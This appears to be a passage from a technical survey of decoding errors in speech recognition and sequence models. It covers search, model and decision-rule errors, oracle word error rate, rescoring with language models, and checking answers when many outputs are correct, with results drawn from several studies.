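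Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using models with up to eight billion parameters. Across questions, more probable answers were usually correct more often, especially in mathematics. But changing the method or its settings to get more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy, and among several answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which was right. These findings are compatible because a model may give high probabilities to its answers on easy questions and low ones on hard questions. Probability then helps to predict which questions the model will get wrong, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

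*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three seven-billion-parameter models on 5,975 reasoning questions. Widening the beam brought no benefit at any width when the models' own probabilities guided the search. None of these experiments found exact modes, so they show only that a more probable answer is often no better.

### Whether the decision rule is a third source of error

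Every wrong output already involves a search error or a model error, but a third class is useful because the term "model error" suggests that more training would fix the problem, which may not be true. When the probabilities in the six-output example were exactly right, further training could not have removed the model errors, but a different decision rule would have cut the word errors by a fifth.

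A decision-rule error, as distinct from a search error or a model error, occurs when the decision rule, even with a perfect search, returns one output although another has higher expected quality under the model. Whether an output counts as an error therefore depends on how quality is measured. If only exact matches count, the model's most probable output has the highest expected quality, so returning it is never a decision-rule error. The diagnosis also depends on the model's probabilities, so it is only as reliable as the model's fit to the data. Samples from the model can help check that fit.

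Yoshida suggests a related test, the oracle criterion, which says that a decoding method should give good results when applied to a perfect model of the training data. Returning the mode fails this test if the data contain enough empty translations. In that case, better training on the same data won't help, but the engineer can either clean the data or change the decoding method.

Decision-rule errors belong in a separate tally, however, because search errors and model errors concern the scores of particular sequences, while a decision-rule error concerns an average over all possible correct outputs. If the speaker said "a cat", returning the mode gives a perfect transcript, even though "the cat" was the better choice on average. All three can also occur on the same input, so their counts would not add up to the number of wrong outputs.

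Changing the decision rule also changes which outputs count as search errors. "The cat" is a search error for a decoder that should return the mode, but optimal for one that should minimise expected WER. If users care about wrong words, an engineer who counts search errors against the mode may use more computing time to reduce them and make the transcripts worse.

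## Oracle WER: whether a better answer was among the candidates

A decoder that keeps several candidates may hold a better transcript than the one it returns. Oracle WER is the word error rate the system would reach if it returned the candidate closest to the reference for each recording. It doesn't depend on the mode or on the model's scores, so it also suits systems that choose their output in some other way. The oracle gap is the WER of the transcripts the system chose minus the Oracle WER. No method of choosing from the same candidates can lower the WER by more than this gap.

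### Computing it for a list and for a lattice

For recording i, let Hᵢ be the list of candidates, rᵢ the reference and Nᵢ the number of words in the reference. Let E(h, rᵢ) be the number of word errors in candidate h. Then:

Oracle WER = 100 × (Σᵢ min over h in Hᵢ of E(h, rᵢ)) / (Σᵢ Nᵢ)

Oracle WER divides the total number of errors across all recordings by the total number of reference words. Averaging the percentages of separate recordings would give short ones too much weight. One error in a one-word recording and one in a nineteen-word recording give a WER of 10%, but the average of the two percentages is 53%.

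Suppose the speaker in the six-output example said "the cap". Beam search with width 2 ends with the candidates "a cat" and "the cat" and returns "a cat", which has a WER of 100%. One of the two words in "the cat" is wrong, so the Oracle WER is 50%. With width 3, the candidates also include "the cap" and the Oracle WER falls to 0%, although the decoder still returns "a cat".

A lattice can hold far too many candidates to check one by one. Boulianne, Povey and Chen (2011), in *lattice-oracle.cc*, a program in the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi, turn the problem into a search for the shortest path:

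1. Remove the scores from the lattice, leaving only the words.
2. Write the reference as a graph with a single path.
3. Build a graph of the possible edits, in which a matching word costs 0 and a substitution, insertion or deletion costs 1.
4. Combine the three graphs, so that each path through the result lines up one candidate with the reference and costs as much as the candidate has errors.
5. Find the cheapest path.

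This is fast because the minimum number of remaining edits depends only on the current position in the lattice and in the reference. When several paths reach the same pair of positions, the program can safely keep only the one with the fewest edits so far. Autoregressive decoders can't do this. A lattice with twenty word nodes and 1,024 candidates has only a few hundred such pairs for a ten-word reference. The program also handles n-best lists once the user converts them to lattices.

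### A different split from search and model errors

WER is by definition the sum of the Oracle WER, which counts errors that no selection from the list could remove, and the oracle gap, which counts errors of selection. The six-output example shows that these two parts do not correspond to search errors and model errors, respectively.

| Reference | Decoder | WER | Oracle WER | Oracle gap | Search error | Model error |
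|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | greedy | 50% | 50% | 0 | yes | no |
| a cab | beam, width 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | no | yes |
| the cap | beam, width 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | no | yes |
| the cap | beam, width 3 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | no | yes |

The first two rows have the same Oracle WER for different reasons. Greedy search pruned "a cat" even though the model scores it highest. The beam's list lacks "a cab" because the model scores it lowest of all six outputs. The last two rows have the same model and returned transcript, but one more candidate lowers the Oracle WER to zero, so the gap between WER and Oracle WER equals the whole WER.

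If the decoder returns its highest-scoring candidate, a gap between its WER and the oracle WER means that a candidate with fewer word errors scored lower (ties aside). If that candidate is the reference, this is a model error. Otherwise, the model has ranked two wrong transcripts in the wrong order, but it may still rank the reference first, since the search may have pruned a reference that outscores both.

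### How much of the gap a better score recovers

An early neural recogniser that wrote out speech character by character, tested on Google voice searches in 2015, had a large gap between its WER and its Oracle WER. With a beam of 32, its WER on clean recordings was 14.1% and its Oracle WER was 4.3%. Rescoring the 32 candidates with a language model lowered the WER to 10.3%, closing about two fifths of the gap. On noisy recordings, the WER was 16.5%, or 12.0% after rescoring, and the Oracle WER was 5.5%. The best conventional system of the time had WERs of 8.0% on clean recordings and 8.9% on noisy ones, so the neural recogniser's candidate lists contained better transcripts than the conventional system produced.

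Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, studied a much more accurate recogniser to find out what its score failed to capture. The recogniser uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network outputs a token or a blank for each short slice of the recording. The decoder then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "c c blank a t t" becomes "cat". Each prediction draws on the whole recording but not on the tokens chosen for other slices, so the recogniser is not autoregressive. Greedy decoding therefore finds the most probable sequence of outputs, though not always the most probable text, because many sequences can produce the same text.

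Greedy decoding had a WER of 6.02% on the 2,864 recordings of the harder LibriSpeech development set. Novosad sampled candidates from a lattice for each recording. With 16 candidates, the Oracle WER was 4.44%, and 23% of recordings had a candidate better than the greedy transcript. With 128 candidates, the Oracle WER was 3.53%, and 34% of recordings had a better candidate.

Novosad first tried to choose better from the 16 candidates using eleven scores, drawn mainly from the recogniser itself. They included the CTC probability of the whole text, the same probability adjusted for length, MBR decoding with the recogniser's own probabilities, and small networks trained to predict which candidates had errors. None gave a statistically significant improvement. Choosing the candidate with the highest CTC probability left the WER at 6.02%, so greedy decoding's failure to maximise that probability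 did not explain the errors. One method lowered the WER to 5.98%, but the gain disappeared when Novosad repeated it with five random seeds.

The external language model was RoBERTa, which hides each token in turn and predicts it from the words on both sides. The sum of the log-probabilities gives a score for how plausible a transcript is as English. Novosad added a weighted version of this score to the recogniser's score and, separately, used it to weight each candidate in MBR decoding, which returned the candidate with the lowest expected number of wrong characters.

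| Method | WER, 16 candidates | WER, 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 6.02% | 6.02% |
| Best score without RoBERTa | 5.99% (not significant) | not reported |
| Recogniser's score plus RoBERTa's | 5.92% | 5.89% |
| MBR weighted by RoBERTa | 5.79% | 5.53% |
| Oracle WER | 4.44% | 3.53% |

MBR with RoBERTa closed 14.7% of the gap when choosing among 16 candidates and 19.8% when choosing among 128. With the same settings on a separate test set, it lowered the WER from 5.96% to 5.42%, which closed 20.7% of the gap.

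Novosad concludes that the recogniser's own information is exhausted and that the missing information is linguistic. The comparison at 16 candidates supports the second conclusion, because MBR with equal weights did no better than greedy decoding, while RoBERTa's weights helped. But plausible English alone was not enough, since picking the candidate RoBERTa scored highest out of 128 raised the WER to 9.75%. Novosad attributes about 73% of the final gain to the MBR rule. Eleven failed methods cannot establish that the acoustic information is exhausted, and Novosad's own suggested next step is to combine the recogniser's internal representation of the audio with text scores.

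RoBERTa ranked the candidates better than the recogniser did when there were many of them. A rank correlation of −1 between score and WER would mean that the score ordered the candidates perfectly. With four candidates, the correlations were similar, at −0.57 for the recogniser and −0.58 for RoBERTa. With 128, they weakened to −0.27 and −0.46. Among recordings that had a better candidate than the greedy transcript, the correlations with 16 candidates were −0.24 for the recogniser and −0.48 for RoBERTa. The recogniser's correlation is weak there partly because this group includes only recordings where its first choice was not the best available.

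Even the best method left about four fifths of the gap open. Of the 964 recordings with a better candidate among the 128, it picked the best one for only 137. But its choice was within one word of the best in 83% of the 964, so most of its misses were small.

The size of the gap poorly predicts how much rescoring will recover. Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara (2026), in *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition*, rescored candidates with probabilities that a large language model had computed in advance for short token sequences. They tested autoregressive recognisers from OpenAI's Whisper family and CTC recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The table gives the best of four variants of their method.

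| Recogniser | Recordings | First choice | Rescored | Oracle WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | LibriSpeech, harder test set | 15.32% | 9.70% | 6.15% |
| Whisper large | LibriSpeech, harder test set | 4.34% | 4.45% | 2.46% |
| Whisper base | meetings | 42.68% | 46.10% | 18.89% |
| HuBERT large | LibriSpeech, harder test set | 4.16% | 4.13% | 2.71% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | LibriSpeech with added noise | 76.90% | 76.62% | 75.61% |

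Whisper base had a gap of almost 24 points on the meetings, but rescoring made its transcripts worse. Whisper small had a gap of 9 points on LibriSpeech, and rescoring closed more than half of it. For wav2vec 2.0 in noise, always choosing the best candidate would have lowered the WER by only 1.3 points.

### Longer lists and different ways of sampling

An extra candidate can lower the Oracle WER but never raise it. A list of every possible output would have an Oracle WER of 0 for any model, and the entire WER would then count as selection error. (For the same reason, the chance that at least one of k answers from a language model is correct rises with k.) An Oracle WER is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the list.

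*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* gives figures for several recognisers on the same telephone calls. One was a Kaldi system that could return very long lists of candidates, and another was Microsoft's commercial service, which returned at most five.

| Candidates per recording | Kaldi system | Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary WER) | 5.94% | 4.01% |
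| 2 | 4.61% | 2.98% |
| up to 5 | not reported | 2.29% |
| 10 | 2.70% | not available |
| 100 | 1.58% | not available |
| 1,000 | 1.09% | not available |

Microsoft's service was more accurate than the Kaldi system with one candidate and with two. The Kaldi system's lowest Oracle WER was better than Microsoft's, but only because the Kaldi system could return 200 times as many candidates.

The way a system draws its candidates matters as much as their number. Novosad's sampler has a setting that controls how widely the candidates scatter over the lattice. These are the results with 16 candidates:

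| Scatter | Oracle WER | Recordings with a better candidate | Average edit distance between candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.44% | 23.2% | 2.65 |
| Medium | 5.18% | 13.1% | 3.82 |
| High | 5.86% | 2.6% | 8.24 |

The most varied lists were the least useful. Their candidates differed from the greedy transcript mostly where it was already right, so the gap between greedy and oracle WER shrank by about 90% even though the model was the same. Novosad first tested TED talks with the high-scatter setting, copied from an early exploratory file, and found a gap of only 1.2% of the greedy WER. With the low-scatter setting, the gap was 19%. From the first result alone, rescoring would have seemed pointless on these talks.

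### Combining words from different candidates

A more lenient version of Oracle WER takes each word from any candidate that has it right. Suppose the speaker in the six-output example said "a cap". Beam search with width 3 ends with "a cat", "the cat" and "the cap". The best of these have one wrong word out of two, so the ordinary Oracle WER is 50%. Combining "a" from the first candidate with "cap" from the third gives the reference, so the more lenient Oracle WER is 0.

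A user of the language-modelling toolkit SRILM proposed this calculation in the mailing-list thread *Computing nbest-error rate from HTK MLF files*. The reply was that the usual n-best error rate isn't calculated this way, but that confusion networks do combine pieces of different candidates. A confusion network is a simplified lattice that lists alternative words for each position in the transcript.

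The two oracles can give very different WERs. Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CHSER*, collected lists of five candidates for recordings of children's speech, which is hard to recognise automatically. The first choices had a WER of 30.5%. Choosing the best whole candidate for each recording would have lowered it to 17.7%, and combining tokens from the candidates in the best way would have lowered it to 8.6%. Shankar and colleagues' best correction model reached 21.8%.

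The lower figure shows that many of the right words were in the lists. It doesn't show that a system could assemble them, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with length and only the reference identifies the right one. No system that returns one of the five candidates could reach the lower figure, so the relevant figure for rescoring is 17.7%.

### Finding out why the right words are missing

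A high Oracle WER leaves the cause open. *Myovox* (2026) describes a system that recognises speech from the electrical activity of facial muscles.

In *Myovox*, the transcripts had a WER of 18.53% and the pooled candidates had an Oracle WER of 9.30%. The paper attributes that 9.30% to words that the acoustic model never proposed, but the errors could also come from words that the decoder pruned or that appeared only in candidates ranked too low to make the list.

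Loosening the pruning and recomputing the Oracle WER is one way to tell these causes apart. The Switchboard study did this with the Kaldi system, using an oracle that chose separately for each phrase from up to 1,000 alternatives. With the default pruning, the Oracle WER was 0.57%. Keeping more of the lattice lowered it to 0.36%, so pruning had removed some of the right words. Adding 28 words that were missing from the system's vocabulary lowered it further, to 0.21%.

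Novosad got the opposite result on speeches from the European Parliament. The greedy WER was 18.29%, and the Oracle WER with 128 candidates was 17.97%. The candidates varied a good deal, but for 91.5% of recordings none was better than the greedy transcript. Loosening the pruning beyond a certain point did not lower the Oracle WER. Novosad attributes this to the model, which concentrated its probability around a wrong transcript instead of spreading it over alternatives closer to the reference. As one would expect, MBR with RoBERTa didn't help, giving a WER of 18.33%.

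The reference transcripts can also inflate the Oracle WER. The parliamentary references contained punctuation, which this recogniser cannot produce. Before Novosad removed it, the Oracle WER was 21.51%, and about 3.5 points of that came from the punctuation. The punctuation raised the greedy WER by almost the same amount, so the gap between the two was nearly unchanged.

### Why a perfect system would still have a gap

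The oracle chooses using the reference, but a real system has only the recording. Suppose again that the probabilities in the six-output example are exactly right, and that the list contains all six outputs. The Oracle WER is then 0, but the best choice without the reference is still "the cat", with an expected WER of 40%. The oracle gap is therefore 40 points, even though neither the model nor the decision rule could be any better.

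Spelling can also create a gap. For one voice search, the 2015 recogniser's list included both "call aaa roadside assistance" and "call triple a roadside assistance". Both are reasonable transcriptions of the same speech, but the second has a WER of 50% if the reference uses "aaa". If the decoder had returned the second, the oracle would have picked the first and the gap would have included two selection errors.

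### Systems that write new text

Oracle WER limits only systems that must return one of the candidates. A language model that reads the candidates and writes its own transcript can achieve a lower WER, as Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) found for West Frisian in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the five best candidates from a CTC recogniser and asked it either to choose one or to write a corrected transcript.

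On a public test set, the recogniser's first choices had a WER of 13.5%, and the Oracle WER was 9.6%. Choosing from the candidate list lowered the WER to 12.1%, while writing new text lowered it to 8.9%, below the Oracle WER.

One of their examples shows how this is possible. The reference is a nine-word sentence about twenty people at an information evening. All five candidates had "de" instead of "der", replaced "mar" ("only") with another word, and split the last word in two. The best candidates had four errors, for an Oracle WER of 44%, and GPT-5.1 chose one with five. When it wrote its own transcript, it got every word right. Even an oracle that combined words from different candidates could not have produced the reference, because three of the nine words were in none of the candidates.

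GPT-5.1 might have seen the public test sentences during training, since much of the text came from Wikipedia. To check whether this explained the improvement, Hao and colleagues recorded 811 more readings, using sentences from a storybook with no electronic edition and sentences written for the study. On these recordings, the first choices had a WER of 21.1% and the Oracle WER was 18.0%, but GPT-5.1's own transcripts had a WER of 13.8%. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

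Writing new text can also introduce errors. On the public set, GPT-5.1 corrected 1,751 errors and introduced 422. Qwen3, a smaller open model, made the transcripts in that set slightly worse unless Hao and colleagues first trained it on Frisian. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language models made some English transcripts better and others worse. On financial news, a model without special instructions raised the WER from 4.9% to 5.8%, although the Oracle WER was 3.6%. On 100 air-travel queries, another model, using correction rules it had written, lowered the WER from 8.2% to 3.9%, below the Oracle WER of 4.9%.

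Beating the oracle is less impressive when the candidate list is short. The Frisian lists had only five candidates, although the recogniser's beam held 50. A longer list would have had a lower Oracle WER, and the same GPT-5.1 transcripts, with a WER of 8.9%, might not have beaten it.

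## Deciding whether to improve the search or the model

Engineers count search errors and model errors to decide whether to improve the search or the model. Ng gives the usual advice, to work on whichever part causes most of the wrong outputs. Koch and colleagues published enough about one speech system to check that advice. They counted both kinds of error, computed oracle word error rates, and reported the system's word error rate after dozens of changes to the search, the scores and the training.

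### A recogniser and a model that corrects it

The system has two neural networks. A CTC recogniser turns a recording into a transcript. A denoising language model then reads the complete transcript and writes a corrected version token by token. It never receives the recording, so it has to infer from the text which words are wrong.

Training the correction model required pairs of faulty and correct text. Koch and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to turn 800 million words of text into about 75,000 hours of audio, then ran the recogniser on it. The recogniser got only about 2% of the words wrong, so they added more errors, for example by masking parts of the audio or swapping in random tokens.

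They compared several ways of decoding, including these four:

- Greedy search with the denoising model.
- Beam search with the denoising model, using a width of 64.
- Rescoring the recogniser's 64 best transcripts.
- Rescoring a mixed list, with 32 transcripts from the recogniser and 32 from the denoising model.

Greedy search and beam search maximise the denoising model's own log-probability. Rescoring uses a combined score. For a recording x, the recogniser's first-choice transcript t and a candidate y, it is:

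score(y) = log P_recogniser(y | x) + λ · log P_denoising(y | t) − μ · log P_prior(y)

The prior estimates the probability that the recogniser assigns to a text before it receives any audio. Subtracting it keeps the system from counting the same information about English twice, though leaving it out made little difference here. Koch and colleagues chose the weights λ and μ on separate development recordings.

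### The counts, in recordings and in words

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* lists 2,939 recordings in the harder LibriSpeech test set, so readers can convert the published percentages to numbers of recordings.

| Decoding | Counted search errors | Model errors | Oracle WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 26 (0.88%) | 1,164 (39.61%) | 4.70% |
| Beam search, 64 | 2 (0.07%) | 1,179 (40.12%) | 1.95% |
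| Recogniser's list, 64 | 26 (0.88%) | 1,074 (36.54%) | 2.17% |
| Both lists, 32 + 32 | 20 (0.68%) | 1,052 (35.79%) | 1.58% |

Model errors rose by 15 between greedy search and the beam of 64, although the model was the same, probably because the beam exposed errors that were already there. If each wrong transcript counts as a search error when the reference scores higher and a model error when the transcript does, greedy search got 1,190 recordings wrong and beam search got 1,181 wrong. The beam removed 24 search errors, but only nine more recordings came out right. In the other 15 cases, on balance, it found a wrong transcript that outscored the reference. Greedy search may have transcribed some of these correctly.

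A WER of 4.46% is compatible with errors on 40% of recordings because a single wrong word makes a whole transcript wrong, and the recordings average about 18 words. The test set has 52,343 reference words, so this WER corresponds to about 2,330 word errors, or two for each wrong transcript. Errors scattered at random would affect about 56% of the recordings, but the actual share is lower because the errors cluster.

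By these counts, all but two of the 1,181 wrong transcripts from the beam of 64 are model errors. Koch and colleagues concluded that the model was the main limitation.

The denoising model's 64 candidates have an Oracle WER of 1.95%, so a perfect choice among them would remove more than half of the word errors. The recogniser's 64 candidates are slightly worse, at 2.17%. A mixed list of the same length reaches 1.58%, which means that the two networks tend to miss different words. On this harder test set, adding the denoising model's candidates therefore lowers the Oracle WER of the recogniser's list by about a quarter. Koch and colleagues say that it nearly halves, which is roughly true of their easiest recordings, where it fell from 0.73% to 0.41%.

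### What the changes did

Given the counts, a wider beam should help little and a better score should help a lot. Mixing the lists should probably help too, given the oracle WERs. Koch and colleagues tried all three on the same test set.

| Change | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the denoising model's beam from 64 to 128 | 4.46% | 4.44% |
| Choose among its 64 candidates by the combined score | 4.46% | 3.95% |
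| Replace half of those 64 with the recogniser's candidates | 3.95% | 3.74% |
| Double both halves of the mixed list | 3.74% | 3.73% |
| Search with the combined score, and correct 32 recogniser transcripts instead of one | 3.72% | 3.54% |
| Widen the beam of that last search from 12 to 32 | 3.54% | 3.53% |

Normally the denoising model's input is only the recogniser's top transcript. In this method, the model computes the probability of a correction given each of the recogniser's 32 best transcripts, and the system averages these probabilities, giving more weight to transcripts the recogniser scores as more likely. If the top transcript has a word wrong, another may have it right.

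Adding more candidates from the same source gained 0.01 or 0.02 points each time. That is too little to matter, since results with the combined score varied by up to 0.06 points around their mean across three models trained from different random seeds. The prediction about the beam was right. An earlier diagnosis of this kind also held up. Zeyer and colleagues had blamed the model after widening their beam from 4 to 32 gained only 0.15 points. When they added a language model to the score, the WER on the harder test set fell from 15.39% to 12.76%.

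The advice to "improve the model" was much less useful than the diagnosis of model error. The changes in the table cut the WER by a fifth, from 4.46% to 3.54%, without retraining either network. Most of these changes technically repair the score, so they fit the diagnosis. But an engineer who took "model error" to mean "collect more data and train again" would have overlooked them.

Counts of individual words, excluding insertions, show why the combined score helped. The recogniser got 2,065 of the reference words wrong. Greedy correction fixed 416 of them but spoiled 451 that had been right. With the combined score and both lists, the system fixed 442 and spoiled only 97. The denoising model was already good at fixing words, but it also changed many correct ones. Adding the recogniser's score reduced those changes because that score depends on the recording.

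Retraining had mixed results. When Koch and colleagues added more deliberate errors to the training text, the WER rose from 4.66% to 4.70% with greedy search but fell from 4.02% to 3.73% with the combined score. Anyone who tested only with greedy search would have rejected the new training. Improving the recogniser also helped. One denoising model reached 4.41% with the recogniser whose errors it had learned from and 3.87% with a better recogniser, without being retrained. All of these gains count as fixing model errors, so separating search errors from model errors doesn't show which change to try.

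### The premises behind the advice

The step from the counts to a remedy depends on four assumptions:

1. The comparison with the reference finds nearly all of the search errors that matter.
2. The number of outputs in a class shows how much quality would improve if that class disappeared.
3. Changing the search or the model leaves the other part's errors as they were.
4. Every improvement is either a better search or a better model.

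None of them holds in general, though some of the failures are harmless.

**Uncounted search errors.** The count of search errors is a lower bound, because the beam may also have missed a higher-scoring output in many of the 1,179 cases counted as model errors. In translation, exact search has shown that the number of uncounted search errors can be large. The undercount often doesn't matter when choosing a remedy, because finding those outputs may not improve the results. Widening the beam and measuring the change in WER is a better way to check whether improving the search would help.

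Even that check can miss a problem when the system rescores a fixed list. With an ordinary language model instead of the denoising one, Koch and colleagues got a WER of 3.84% by rescoring the recogniser's list and 3.70% by using the same language model during the search. *Leveraging Cross-Utterance Context For ASR Decoding* (2023) reports a larger difference on meeting recordings. Compared with greedy search, rescoring lowered the WER by 2.0 to 2.1 points, while using the language model inside beam search lowered it by 2.4 to 2.5 because it found better transcripts that were missing from the list.

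Some wrong transcripts contain many more word errors than others. Going from greedy search to a beam of 64 removed 24 counted search errors, about 2% of the wrong transcripts, but it removed 5% of the word errors. A few recordings can strongly affect a comparison of word errors. In one, the recogniser's transcript was perfect, but greedy correction added 26 words of repetitive nonsense about a yacht. Koch and colleagues found three more like it. The four together contained 184 word errors, or 0.35 points of WER, though they would barely change a count of wrong recordings. Without them, greedy correction would have had a WER of about 4.35%, slightly better than the recogniser's own 4.44% instead of clearly worse.

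Reducing both search errors and model errors does not always lead to better output. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) studies translation models whose next-token probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The training setting with the fewest search errors and model errors did not have the best BLEU score.

A better model can make the search harder. *Large-scale Language Model Rescoring on Long-form Data* (2023) describes recognisers that predict each token from the audio and only the last two tokens. Partial transcripts that end in the same two tokens can share a state in the lattice, which lets a small beam store many combinations. Adding a language model that uses the whole history prevents this sharing, so the beam may need to be wider.

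A stored list causes a similar problem. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling* warns that a list made with a weak language model may be too restrictive to show the benefit of a stronger one, so it rescores lattices. *Long-span language modeling for speech recognition* (2019) removes the restriction artificially by adding the reference to the list. For a fair comparison, the study computed acoustic scores for the reference and the other candidates in the same way. With the reference on the list, one language model had a WER of 5.68% with only the current sentence as context and 4.79% when it could also use the rest of the paragraph. This is an optimistic test of what the model could do with better candidates, because a real decoder would still have to find the reference.

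Improving the score can also make a wider search worthwhile. Dalal and colleagues explain that when a decoder picks the highest of many noisy scores, it tends to pick a candidate whose score was raised by noise, and this effect grows with the number of candidates. More search helps only while the true difference in quality is larger than the expected boost from noise. If the difference is small compared with the noise, their formula gives a useful beam width of 1. If it is 2.33 times the noise, the formula gives 16 candidates, which is a beam width of 4 in their experiments. An engineer who gave up on a wider beam should therefore try it again after improving the score.

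Tuning also links the search and the model. Koch and colleagues tuned their weights on lists of candidates, and one model's results were very poor at a beam width of 2 because the list was too short to give good weights. A width of 1 gives only one candidate, so they used weights tuned on a longer list, which worked. *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias* tuned its length settings at a width of 64 and used them at all other widths, including 5,000. Some of the damage at 5,000 may therefore come from settings that didn't suit that width. The settings can't explain all of it, because the plain score has no such settings and also got worse.

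Replacing half of the denoising model's candidates with the recogniser's lowered the word error rate (WER) by 0.21 points, four times as much as doubling the number of candidates from the denoising model. Using two candidates, one from each network, gave a WER of 4.02%, about the same as using 16 from the denoising model alone.

It is hard to say whether adding candidates from a second network improves the search or the model. Apart from any retuning of the weights, the combined score is the same, and a new candidate wins only by outscoring the old ones, so by definition the system was making search errors under that score. But a wider beam barely reduced the word error rate. The useful candidates reached the list because the second network had learned to rank transcripts differently.

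Giving the model more information can also reduce errors, although classifying them as search or model errors doesn't point to this remedy. Koch and colleagues trained a denoising model whose input was the recogniser's five most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, instead of a single transcript. Its WER with greedy search was 3.91%, compared with 4.60% for a model given only the transcript. The transcript-only model's errors were model errors, but they were partly caused by the transcript leaving out information that was available in the recogniser.

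### Matching results to remedies

Since the counts aren't enough to decide between improving the search and improving the model, it helps to try a quick version of each, separately and together. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions by retrieving several passages in turn, where each passage affects the next query. The older training method always supplies the correct earlier passages, while the new one supplies the passages the system retrieved, including its mistakes. The figures give the percentage of questions for which the system retrieved every passage needed.

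| Data set | Training | Greedy | Beam width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | older | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| MuSiQue | new | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| HotpotQA-Long | older | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| HotpotQA-Long | new | 28.3% | 30.3% |

The new training with greedy search beat the older training with a beam of 4 on both data sets, using less than a third as many queries. With the new training, the beam added almost nothing on MuSiQue but still gained two points on HotpotQA-Long. Testing the new training and the beam only separately would not have revealed that difference.

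When there is no time for such an experiment, the pattern of results across beam widths and candidate lists is still a better guide than the error counts alone. For example, the recogniser in *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) stopped improving at a beam width of 16 but had a large oracle gap, which correctly suggested that rescoring would help.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to try | Example |
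|---|---|---|---|
| Many counted search errors, and the WER falls as the beam widens | The decoder prunes good outputs | A wider beam or looser pruning | Berger and colleagues, with an external language model |
| The WER stays flat as the beam widens, and the Oracle WER is far below it | Good candidates score too low | Rescoring, a combined score or another decision rule | *Listen, Attend and Spell* |
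| The Oracle WER is close to the WER, and looser pruning doesn't lower it | The candidates share the same errors | Another source of candidates, a richer input or more training | Novosad, on parliamentary speeches |
| Two lists together have a lower Oracle WER than either list alone at the same total length | The systems make different errors | Mixing the lists and combining the scores | Koch and colleagues |
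| A stronger model helps little on the usual list but much more once the list includes the reference | The list is too limited | A lattice, or using the stronger model during the search | *Long-span language modeling for speech recognition* describes the test |
| The output gets worse as the beam widens | Bad outputs have high scores | A correction for length or another decision rule, with a narrow beam until then | Stahlberg and Byrne |
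| Results break down at a beam width not used for tuning | The weights don't suit that width | Retuning before comparing widths | Koch and colleagues, at width 2 |
| A few outputs contain a large share of the word errors | Runaway text | Reading those outputs first, then adding a score that depends on the input | Koch and colleagues, with greedy search |

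## When many outputs are correct or another model guides the search

A recording usually has one correct transcript, but a mathematics problem can have many correct answers. A program can often recognise them. To check an integral, for example, it differentiates the answer and compares the result with the original function. With such a checker, the definition of a search error stays the same, s(o) < s(m), because it never depended on the reference. The definition of a model error has to change. If C is the set of all correct outputs:

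Model error: s(c) < s(m) for every c in C.

In other words, some wrong output outscores every correct one, so even a perfect search would return a wrong answer.

### Why scoring one known solution is not enough

Suppose a model has to integrate 2x + 2. Both x² + 2x and (x + 1)² are correct, since they differ only by a constant, and the reference is x² + 2x. Two models give the probabilities below, and the decoder returns the wrong answer, x² + x, for both.

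| Output | Correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)² | yes | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| x² + x | no | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| x² + 2x (reference) | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All others together | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only model B makes a model error. Model A's mode is (x + 1)², which is correct, so the decoder made a pure search error there. Comparing the output's score with the reference's suggests a model error in both cases, because the output scores higher under both models. A reference that scores higher than the output still proves a search error.

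Model B gives the two correct forms a total probability of 0.50, more than the wrong answer's 0.40. A program that recognised the forms as equivalent could add their probabilities and return the right answer without changing the model.

Sometimes the correct answers differ in substance, so adding up their probabilities makes no sense. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) study questions such as which variables a researcher should control for when measuring the effect of a treatment. Several sets of variables may be valid. In their numerical example, four valid answers split a probability of 0.6 equally, so each has 0.15, while one invalid answer has 0.4. The invalid answer therefore tends to win a vote among sampled answers, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. In practice, they found that an invalid answer won the vote outright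 in 226 (39%) of the 576 sets of sampled answers that contained at least one valid answer.

Their alternative is a program that checks each answer against a graph of causes and effects. In one audited subset, 11 of the 21 valid answers it chose differed from the answer listed in the benchmark. Comparing answers only with the listed one would have counted all 11 as wrong.

### Search and model errors in symbolic integration

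*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) applied the broader definition to a small Transformer that wrote integrals token by token, defining both search errors and model errors in terms of "any correct solution". The network is far behind current systems, but the study shows how hard it is to prove a model error when many answers are correct.

On ordinary test problems, they compared the score of one known solution with the scores of the ten candidates from beam search.

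| Problems | Known solution scored below | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The top candidate was wrong | the top candidate | 91.6% |
| All ten candidates were wrong | the tenth candidate | 65.2% |

In the 91.6%, a perfect search would not have returned the known solution. In the remaining 8.4%, the known solution outscored the output, so the decoder made a search error. In the 65.2%, at least ten wrong answers outscored the known solution, so even a perfect list of the ten best would have left it out. In the remaining 34.8%, the beam missed at least one of the ten best, but a perfect list might still have left out the known solution.

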